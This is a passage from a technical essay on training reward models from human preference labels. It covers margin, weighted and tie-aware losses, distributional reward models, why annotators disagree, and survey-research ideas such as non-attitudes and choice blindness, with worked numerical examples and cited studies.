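But the assumption can easily fail. If 55% of labellers call the first egg answer slightly better and 45% call the second slightly better, the average grade is 0.525, and the fitted gap is 0.10 instead of 0.20. Liu and colleagues generated their labels from an existing reward model in a way that made the assumption true, so their experiments don't show whether human labels satisfy it.

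A bigger problem is that labellers may all share a slight preference. In its guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA told labellers to call the shorter answer slightly better if two answers were otherwise tied. The first egg answer has 21 words and the second has 29. If labellers saw no other difference and followed the rule, they would all rate the first "slightly better".

The share of people who prefer the first answer would then be 100%, but the grade would be 0.75. The reward gap should be very large if the score is meant to predict choices, but small if it is meant to show how much better an answer is. A single gap can't do both, so a team that uses strength words as grades has to decide which it wants.

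### Margins and weights

For Llama 2, Meta kept hard labels but added a margin $m$ that depended on preference strength:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". A milder version used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. When the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, the same loss that equal scores give without a margin. A margin of 3 raises it to 2.13.

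With a margin of zero, the margin loss is the same as the ordinary loss. The closest choices therefore still have hard labels, which push the gap between the two answers' scores up without limit. The margin loss favors larger gaps on clear choices, but it doesn't train the reward model to give close answers similar scores.

Margins also make it harder to read scores as probabilities. Suppose again that 95% of people choose the refusal in the threat pair, and that every label on the pair has a margin of 3. The best-fitting gap is then about 5.89, twice the original 2.94. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 5.89 means 99.7% of people prefer the refusal. This overstatement can matter in reinforcement learning, where larger scores count for more against the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

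Wang and colleagues put the strength outside the logarithm instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

In this scaled loss, $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. At a gap of 1, the loss stays at 0.31 for a "slightly better" pair and rises to 0.94 for a "much better" one. Wang and colleagues argue that this should make training less sensitive to labelling errors, which they expect to be more common among slight preferences. Discarding pairs is an extreme version of the same idea. Llama 3's rule amounts to giving the top two ratings a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

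They also criticise the margin loss for penalising correct predictions. If the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one and the margin is 3, the reward model already favours the right answer, but its loss is still higher than 2. They worry that this could move the model away from predictions it gets right. The margin loss can't do this directly, because it always pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. Any harm would have to come from changing the scores of other answers.

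The scaled loss can also favour the answer that fewer people prefer. Suppose 55% of people find the first egg answer slightly better and 45% find the second much better. The weights are 0.55 for the first and 1.35 for the second, so the fitted gap is about 0.90 in favour of the second. NVIDIA's filter prevents this within a single pair, because "slightly better" for one answer and "much better" for the other are too far apart for it to keep both votes. It could still happen across similar pairs. A team that weights by strength has therefore partly decided whether a strong minority should outweigh a mild majority, which is a separate question from how to handle noise.

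Average strength also hides how much labellers differ. Three votes of 2 have the same average as votes of 1, 2 and 3, but give better reason to expect a fourth vote of 2. In 2026, Khorasani and colleagues proposed a version of direct preference optimisation with margins normalised by uncertainty. As a simple illustration, suppose a team divides the average strength by one plus the standard deviation of the votes. The margin would be 2 for three votes of 2, and 1 for votes of 1, 2 and 3. At a gap of 1, the loss would be 1.31 for the first set and 0.69 for the second.

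### Predicting ties

An older approach treats a tie as a third possible outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, people name a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than a threshold. The chances of the two possible wins are

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda e^{\Delta}},$$

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The threshold parameter $\lambda$ is at least 1, and at exactly 1 there are no ties and the model becomes Bradley–Terry. With $\lambda = 2$, two equal answers win, lose and tie a third of the time each. With a gap of 1, the first answer wins 57.6% of the time, loses 15.5% and ties 26.9%.

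The Rao–Kupper formula for a win is the same as in the margin loss, with a margin of $\ln\lambda$, or about 0.69 when $\lambda$ is 2. In both, an answer needs a larger score gap to be a likely winner. But the Rao–Kupper model is also trained on ties, which bring the two scores back together, and the margin loss has no term that does this.

In Davidson's model of 1970, ties work slightly differently:

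$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}.$$

A larger $\nu$ means more ties, and $\nu = 1$ again makes a win, a loss and a tie equally likely when the two answers are equally good. With $\nu = 1$ and a gap of $\Delta = 1$, the first answer wins 50.6% of the time, loses 18.6% and ties 30.7%. The ratio of wins to losses is $e^{\Delta}$, as in Bradley–Terry, whatever the value of $\nu$.

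This difference affects what happens when a team discards ties. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the team has many labels on the pair. The team can drop the ties or count each as half a win for each side, then fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

| How labellers produce ties | Fitted gap if the team drops ties | Fitted gap if ties count half each |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, $\lambda = 2$ | 1.31 | 0.90 |
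| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Dropping ties loses data. It leaves the gap correct if labellers behave as in Davidson's model, but makes it almost a third too large if they behave as in the Rao–Kupper model. Counting ties as half makes the gap too small in both cases. These methods don't change which answer scores higher, so a team that only uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers has less reason to care which one it uses.

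Liu and colleagues argue that tie models are unnecessarily complicated for reward models. Predicting a draw is useful in football, but a reward model only needs to capture which answers people prefer and by how much. The Rao–Kupper model also adds a threshold that developers must tune, and a five-level version would need two more. However, developers could estimate the thresholds from the data along with the scores. Graded labels also require such choices, such as whether "slightly better" should be 0.75 or 0.8.

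The next table puts the egg pair through each loss when the reward model currently favours the first answer by a gap of 1.

| Label on the pair | Loss at a gap of 1 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| First answer better, hard label | 0.31 | No limit |
| Equal, counted half each | 0.81 | 0 |
| Grade of 0.7 for the first answer | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| First answer better, margin of 1 | 0.69 | No limit |
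| First answer slightly better, scaled loss | 0.31 | No limit |
| First answer much better, scaled loss | 0.94 | No limit |
| First answer better, Rao–Kupper with $\lambda = 2$ | 0.55 | No limit |
| Tie, Rao–Kupper with $\lambda = 2$ | 1.31 | 0 |

Equal labels, ties and grades below 1 can reduce a reward gap that is already too large. With the other losses, a single label always widens the gap, and only labels favoring the other answer, on this pair or similar ones, can narrow it.

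### What "slightly better" and "tie" mean

All methods that use preference strength face the objection that people use the strength labels differently. One person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", and a loss function that assigns each label a fixed value will treat this difference in vocabulary as a difference in quality.

Discarding close choices doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose two labellers each judge 100 pairs. One calls the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better" in 60 of them, and the other, who is more cautious, in only 20. Under Llama 3's rule, three quarters of the remaining labels would come from the first labeller. A graded or scaled loss would keep the cautious labeller's labels but give them less influence.

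Instructions to labellers can define the strength labels. NVIDIA's labellers were supposed to use "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of personal taste, and only if both answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" was for large differences, for example if only one answer was correct. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the prompt asked for a list marked with lower-case letters. The losing answer used capitals and contained false statements about respiration, so the other answer counted as "much better".

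Definitions like these probably make labels more consistent, but they also change what strength measures. It then reflects how serious an answer's faults are under the guidelines more than how strongly the labeller feels. Liu and colleagues define strength as the share of the population who would agree, which differs from both. A team could also adjust for each person's habits, as the summarisation researchers did when they gave each labeller a separate confidence threshold, but it would need enough labels from each person to estimate how they use the scale.

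A tie label can mean that two answers are equally good, that both are bad, or that the labeller can't tell which is better. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". For a task in which a robot had to balance a pendulum, the instructions warned that there would be many ties in which the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. Two fallen pendulums are equally bad, so it is correct to treat them as equal, but two pendulums off the screen may be doing very different things, so labelling them equal would be misleading.

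Llama 2's labellers had one option for "negligibly better / unsure". Someone who thought the two egg answers were equally good would choose it, and so might someone who couldn't tell which of two medical answers was correct. If a team treats both labels as ties, the reward model learns to give similar scores to a correct medical answer and a wrong one. Discarding both labels is safer, because the model then learns nothing from either pair.

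NVIDIA's form for HelpSteer2-Preference let labellers mark that neither answer was valid, and the researchers excluded those labels. In their example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and both answers are wrong by several hours. The form had no option for two equally good answers, because the researchers wanted labellers to look harder for small differences. Some labellers still wrote in their explanations that the answers were equal.

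Separate options for "equal", "can't tell" and "both bad" would remove much of this confusion. A team could count "equal" as half for each side and leave out "can't tell". It could also leave out "both bad", unless labellers said that the answers were equally bad. But more options make it easier to avoid a difficult decision, which is why Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to use "can't tell" only if they were truly confused. If a form combined these cases under one button, a team would have to ask labellers about the pairs again to find out which they meant.

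## The view that disagreement shows people want different things

Labellers can disagree because they want different things. Someone standing at the stove may want the egg timings in ten words, while someone who has never boiled an egg may want every step. If each chooses the answer that suits them, both labels are correct, and more careful labelling won't make them match. Filtering, grades and margins all assume a single scale of quality, which would mean that a labeller who disagrees with the majority has probably misjudged the difference.

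On this view, a split among annotators reflects differences among the chatbot's future users. If half of those users want short answers, the chatbot can ask which length they prefer, remember what each user likes, or answer briefly and offer more. If the team replaces the split with a majority vote, the chatbot will keep giving half the users answers of the wrong length, and the team won't see the problem in its data.

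Stricter instructions can make labellers agree but also make their labels less sensible. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get high agreement, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would accept.

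### Diverging preferences in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied what labellers disagree about, using two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four labellers judged each pair, and could call it a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five labellers each. The researchers used its ratings from before NVIDIA's filtering, and counted a one-point difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

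A pair counted as diverging if labellers preferred different answers and at least one of them called their preference significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeller who significantly preferred it. The egg pair would not count as diverging if everyone called their preference slight, so these figures leave out the mildest close choices.

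These rates don't by themselves show that labellers have different tastes. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer in every pair, but each labeller marks the wrong one 10% of the time. With four labellers, 34% of pairs would contain opposing labels, and with three labellers 27% would. MultiPref may have the higher rate partly because more people judged most of its pairs. Small misjudgements are a weaker explanation when labellers mark significant preferences for opposite answers, though someone who misreads an answer can still click "significantly better".

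To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Four concern refusals and safety, and the table shows the other six. The shares overlap because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
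| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt.

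Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. When they compared complete sets of causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers agreed much more often than chance, but still often disagreed about why a pair had divided people.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than labelling errors. Their ten categories can't fully support this, because they all describe the prompt or the answers, and none covers labellers who didn't read carefully. Two answers usually differ in length or layout, so a researcher looking for a cause of disagreement will often find one. Classifying pairs on which labellers agreed would show whether such differences are more common when labellers disagree.

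### Why one score cannot represent a divided population

Suppose two groups of equal size judge the necklace answers. Everyone in the first group values the short answer at 3 and the long one at 0, and everyone in the second group does the reverse. Under Bradley–Terry, each group picks its favourite about 95% of the time, so each answer wins half the time overall and the fitted reward gap is zero. The gap is also zero in a population where everyone values both answers at 1.5, because each answer again wins half the time.

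| | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the short answer | 3 to half, 0 to half | 1.5 to everyone |
| Value of the long answer | 0 to half, 3 to half | 1.5 to everyone |
| Share choosing the short answer | 50% | 50% |
| Fitted reward gap | 0 | 0 |
| Average value if all users get the same answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average value if each user gets their favourite | 3 | 1.5 |

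Finding out what each user likes could double the value of a chatbot's answers in the divided population but would add nothing in the indifferent one. As with the 55% split on the egg pair, the reward gap can't show which population the labels came from.

A single score can still favor a compromise. If a medium-length answer is worth 2 to both groups, about 57% of people will choose it over the short answer and about 57% will choose it over the long one, so a reward model will learn to score it highest. But someone has to write that answer and include it in the comparisons.

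In practice, reward models often don't even learn a score gap near zero. Zhang and colleagues trained several from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the predicted chance that people would prefer the answer with the higher score. For a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes, this chance averaged 79% when no labeller opposed the majority's choice and 66% when most labellers had called a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 67% and 58%. The figures can't fall below 50%, because they refer to whichever answer the reward model favours, so random variation in the scores accounts for part of the 66%.

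The researchers found that reward models made similar predictions for diverging pairs and high-agreement pairs, even after training on every label. The similarity was weaker for a reward model that predicted HelpSteer2's average ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 when labellers agreed and 0.86 on ties. On diverging pairs it was 1.22, about halfway between. The gap was slightly larger, at 1.34, where people were most divided, with each answer significantly preferred by at least one labeller.

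Replacing human labellers with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. One such judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of its high-agreement pairs, compared with 43% of ties.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a single score means when people differ. The researchers call anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see "hidden context", such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed. They proved that if labellers compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

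Votes don't show how much people care. In the researchers' example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of students lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, students gain 1.2 points on average. But 80% vote against including it, so the fitted reward is about 1.39 higher for leaving it out.

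Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data. They also found that scores from ordinary training still rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Disagreement is therefore most harmful when it affects some answers more than others, as with the Pell Grant.

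Counting how strongly people feel can cater to those with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Labellers can also have a reason to misreport what they want, as voters can under the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single chatbot for a mixed population is the one with the highest average reward across types of user. Finding that chatbot may require knowing each labeller's type, which datasets often don't record.

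### Predicting a spread of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In the simplest version, the scores for answer $A$ follow a normal curve with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

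where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data, without giving the reward model information about which task a pair came from. The share of variation in scores that the model attributed to the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. This drop showed that something hidden was affecting the labels.

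A version of the method that predicted probabilities for a set of fixed scores preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 32.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Penalising answers with uncertain scores cut the 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But the disagreement in this test came from a difference in instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method can find differences of taste.

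The formula also has a weakness on close choices. If the two means are equal, it gives 50% whatever the spreads are, so labels that record only the winner can't separate the divided necklace population from the indifferent one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained on ties and preference strengths. Their method has four steps:

1. The reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer.
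2. These give a normal curve for the difference between the two scores. Its variance is $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$, where $\rho$ is higher when more labellers called a tie, because people tend to give similar answers similar scores.
3. Fixed cut-offs divide the curve into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for $A$, and anything larger is a significant one. The same cut-offs apply to $B$ on the negative side.
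4. Training adjusts the predictions until the area under each part of the curve is close to the share of labellers who gave that label.

If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, as in the divided population, the curve predicts that 31% of people will significantly prefer each answer and 13% will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it predicts that 90% will call a tie. The labels look very different even though the winner's share is 50% in both cases. However, a labeller who uses "significantly" freely will make an answer look more divisive.

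Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test how well the models could find diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement, and for the new models they also counted a large predicted spread.

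| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with strengths and ties | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model raises AUROC on MultiPref by 0.16, from 0.458 to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy. The gain looks large partly because the ordinary model did worse than guessing. Its gaps tended to be bigger on diverging pairs than on high-agreement ones, so treating a large gap as the sign of disagreement would have raised its AUROC to 0.542 and cut the gain to about 0.07. The new model still ranks a high-agreement pair as more divisive than a diverging one nearly four times in ten. Zhang and colleagues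 suggest using such models to remove divisive pairs or handle them separately, but they left training a chatbot this way to future work.

Two papers from 2026 try to improve on this. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so winners alone can't determine the size of the spread. To determine it, they ask whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high bar, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

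In their experiments, however, the judgements about the bars came from other reward models or AI judges. With one such judge and training on MultiPref, their model's accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, its accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary model. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may therefore come from the stronger model's assessment of the answers rather than from a better account of how people differ.

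In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object to using a normal curve. In the divided population, the curve would peak at 1.5 for each necklace answer, a value nobody holds. Their network turns random noise into a possible score, and repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, the network produced separate groups of scores for 63.2% of answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other.

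They also report that 28.2% of HelpSteer2 answers had separate clusters of helpfulness ratings. This is weak evidence of distinct groups of people because each answer had few ratings. Suppose opinion has a single peak, with 40% of people giving the middle rating, 20% giving each rating next to it and 10% giving each extreme. Three labellers drawn at random would still leave an unused rating between two used ones about 40% of the time.

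### Margins from wider agreement

A simpler proposal keeps the single score but takes account of how many other people would agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, were concerned with prompts that have several good answers and with pairs whose answers are paraphrases, such as "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris". They added a margin to the loss, as Meta had done for Llama 2, but based it on agreement instead of one labeller's preference strength. If $k$ out of $n$ people choose the first answer, the margin is

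$$m = \frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}.$$

A unanimous choice has a margin of 1, an eight-to-two split 0.6, and an even split 0. Collecting extra human labels would have been expensive, so the researchers asked a Llama 3 model to choose ten times. The resulting margins may measure the model's uncertainty more than how much people differ, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for using language models in place of human labelers is mixed.

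Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The margin raised the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, and left it at 0.80 on the 44 with one right answer. On the 26 paraphrase pairs, the correlation rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, and the ordinary reward model had already done about as well on them as on the rest. The sample is too small to say much about wording. Like Meta's margins, the method does not directly bring the scores of an evenly split pair together.

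### Taste, inattention and different readings of the task

Labellers may disagree about length because they have different tastes, because one of them skimmed the long answer, or because they understood the task differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean thorough and the other quick to use. Zhang and colleagues assigned causes by reading the pairs, without asking the labellers, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart. A distributional reward model can't separate them either, since carelessness and taste both widen the spread of labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as a kind of hidden context for the same reason.

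Kraus and Kroll argue that even when a task depends on personal beliefs, some of the disagreement is noise from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Even after these checks, participants did not always repeat a "much better" choice three days later, so when two people strongly prefer opposite responses, that doesn't prove a lasting difference between them.

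MultiPref allows a partial test, because two of the four labellers on each pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them. That rate could arise without any real difference between experts and crowdworkers. If every labeller in both groups had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer, the groups would pick opposite winners in about 11% of such pairs.

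Another of Jha's results fits the taste explanation better. The two groups' majority labels differed about as often when the answers came from models far apart in quality (51.4%) as when they came from closely matched models (48.1%). If disagreement were mostly error, it should become rarer as the difference in quality grows. The comparison is rough, because a weaker model can still write the better answer to a particular prompt.

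Following the same people across many pairs would be a stronger test. Someone who prefers short answers should choose them consistently, while careless choices should show no such pattern. MultiPref's 189 labellers judged about 225 pairs each, which may be enough to look for this. A consistent pattern could also come from understanding the task differently, so a team would have to clarify the instructions and see whether the disagreement remains. To check for inattention, the team could record how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) introduces a dataset of such recordings, with estimates of how much attention a labeller paid to each word.

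According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated judgements can help distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous item from disagreement caused by a labeller's stable habits, a difference between groups or a change of context. Few public datasets include the data needed to do this. PRISM covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, but Jha notes that no two of them judged the same item. HelpSteer2 originally came with only average ratings, and NVIDIA released the individual ratings later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges other developers to publish each labeller's choices.

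## The view that many labels on close choices are not preferences

A labeller who is asked which answer about eggs is better has to pick one, even if they would be equally happy with either. The label then looks exactly like one from a person who has a preference. Neither error nor taste explains a label given without a preference, since both explanations assume that the labeller preferred one of the answers.

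The effect of these labels depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose 20 of 100 labellers prefer the first egg answer, which is shorter, and the other 80 don't care. If the 80 choose at random, the first answer gets 60% of the labels, and the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in its favour. But if 65% of them choose the second answer because longer answers look more thorough, the second wins by 52 to 48. The reward model then learns to give a higher score to an answer that nobody preferred. A team can randomise positions to cancel out a habit of clicking on the right, but it can't randomise length in the same way because length is part of the answer.

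### Answers without opinions

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from survey research. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 paper by the political scientist Philip Converse, reported on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

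Converse found that answers in the first and second interviews predicted answers in the third equally well. If people had gradually changed their minds, the second interview would have been the better predictor. He proposed that each question divides the public into people with a fixed opinion and people who answer at random. This model fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

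On this model, if 13 in 20 people match their earlier answer, only about 30% had an opinion, since the other 70% would match half the time. However, the figure would be the same if everyone had a mild opinion and gave their favoured answer about 77% of the time. Counting how many people stay on one side through three interviews doesn't separate the two explanations, because the share would be 47.5% under either. A few repeated answers therefore can't show whether a labeller has no preference or a weak one.

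Converse had other evidence that people differed. Those who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, almost as stable as party loyalty. This also weakens the objection that the questions were badly written, because the same wording produced stable answers from people who cared about the subject.

The psychologist Slovic argued in *The construction of preference* (1995) that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them. He based this partly on "preference reversals", in which two methods that should give the same ranking give different ones. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. Slovic asked in what sense a preference exists if it depends on how it is measured. In HelpSteer2-Preference, ratings and choices conflicted mainly when the ratings were equal, so this problem may be largely confined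 to close choices.

Labellers who disagree about what "helpful" means may each have a firm preference, but they are answering different questions. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, so personalising the chatbot would be the wrong response to it.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether labels are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They divide labellers' answers into four kinds.

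| Kind of answer | How it comes about | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | The answer changes when the same item comes back | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
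| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the item, misunderstands the task or clicks carelessly | The answer depends on order or makes no sense for the item | Fix the form or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not a settled one | The answer stays much the same | Use it for training |

A team could test whether a label on the egg pair reflects a preference by showing the pair again after a break, swapping the answers' positions, or asking which answer "assists the user effectively" instead of which is more "helpful". It could also check whether a labeller who chose the shorter egg answer prefers short answers about boiling rice. None of these tests would show that labellers understand "helpful" differently, because someone who always takes it to mean "informative" will answer consistently. The team would need to interview labellers or compare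 groups of them to find that out.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that labellers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that a constructed preference can still be useful. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. Such a person would repeat their previous choice only 62.5% of the time, so a team that discarded everyone with low consistency would lose some real preferences.

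People who hold this view also argue that a better model of label noise can't replace these distinctions, because a label from someone with no preference contains no information about values, however a team models it. This argument is more convincing when labellers have no preference because they can't judge the answers than when the answers differ only in wording. If only the wording differs, a lack of preference is a reason to give both answers similar scores.

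### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to chatbots and scored the chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored answers to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart.

People may have contradicted themselves in fewer than a fifth of cases. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the chatbot's answers were the same in only 65, so many of the different scores may reflect real differences between answers. The overall rate is also uncertain. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, found 55% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain why this pool is so much larger.

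The researchers then examined the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

| Classification | Pairs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
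| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of pairs that the researchers selected for being inconsistent. They don't say how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the figure can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, as they acknowledge.

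The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' own view of what people could plausibly care about. All 44 pairs failed the same test, because one person had given the same answer two different scores. The researchers classed a pair as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no reasonable preference about its content. They classed all 18 pairs involving greetings and other small talk this way, and seven of the eight involving factual questions, but none of the other 18. They present this pattern as support for the classification, but it largely results from how they classified the pairs.

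Other explanations for the greeting are possible. PRISM's participants scored answers during conversations, so this person may have been judging the conversation as a whole. They may also have been inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, though someone who passes can still be careless about a greeting.

PRISM's scores also differ from choices between two answers. Someone may score everything 40 points higher on a good day and still prefer the same answer about eggs. Choices avoid this problem because the labeller compares both answers at once. The closest test that used choices is the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. People repeated so few of their "slightly better" choices that many could have been non-attitudes, but they could also have been weak preferences.

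### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people for "choice blindness", psychologists' term for people's failure to notice that someone else has changed their choice. In the first choice blindness experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph as their choice. Participants reported only 13% of the swaps at the time.

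Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single answer on a new page and asked why they had preferred it. For four of these choices per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials and did not report it in the other 182 (91%). Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four swaps.

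Wu used language models, with manual checks, to work out which answer each written reason referred to.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fits the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fits the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

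In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

### What an unreported swap can show

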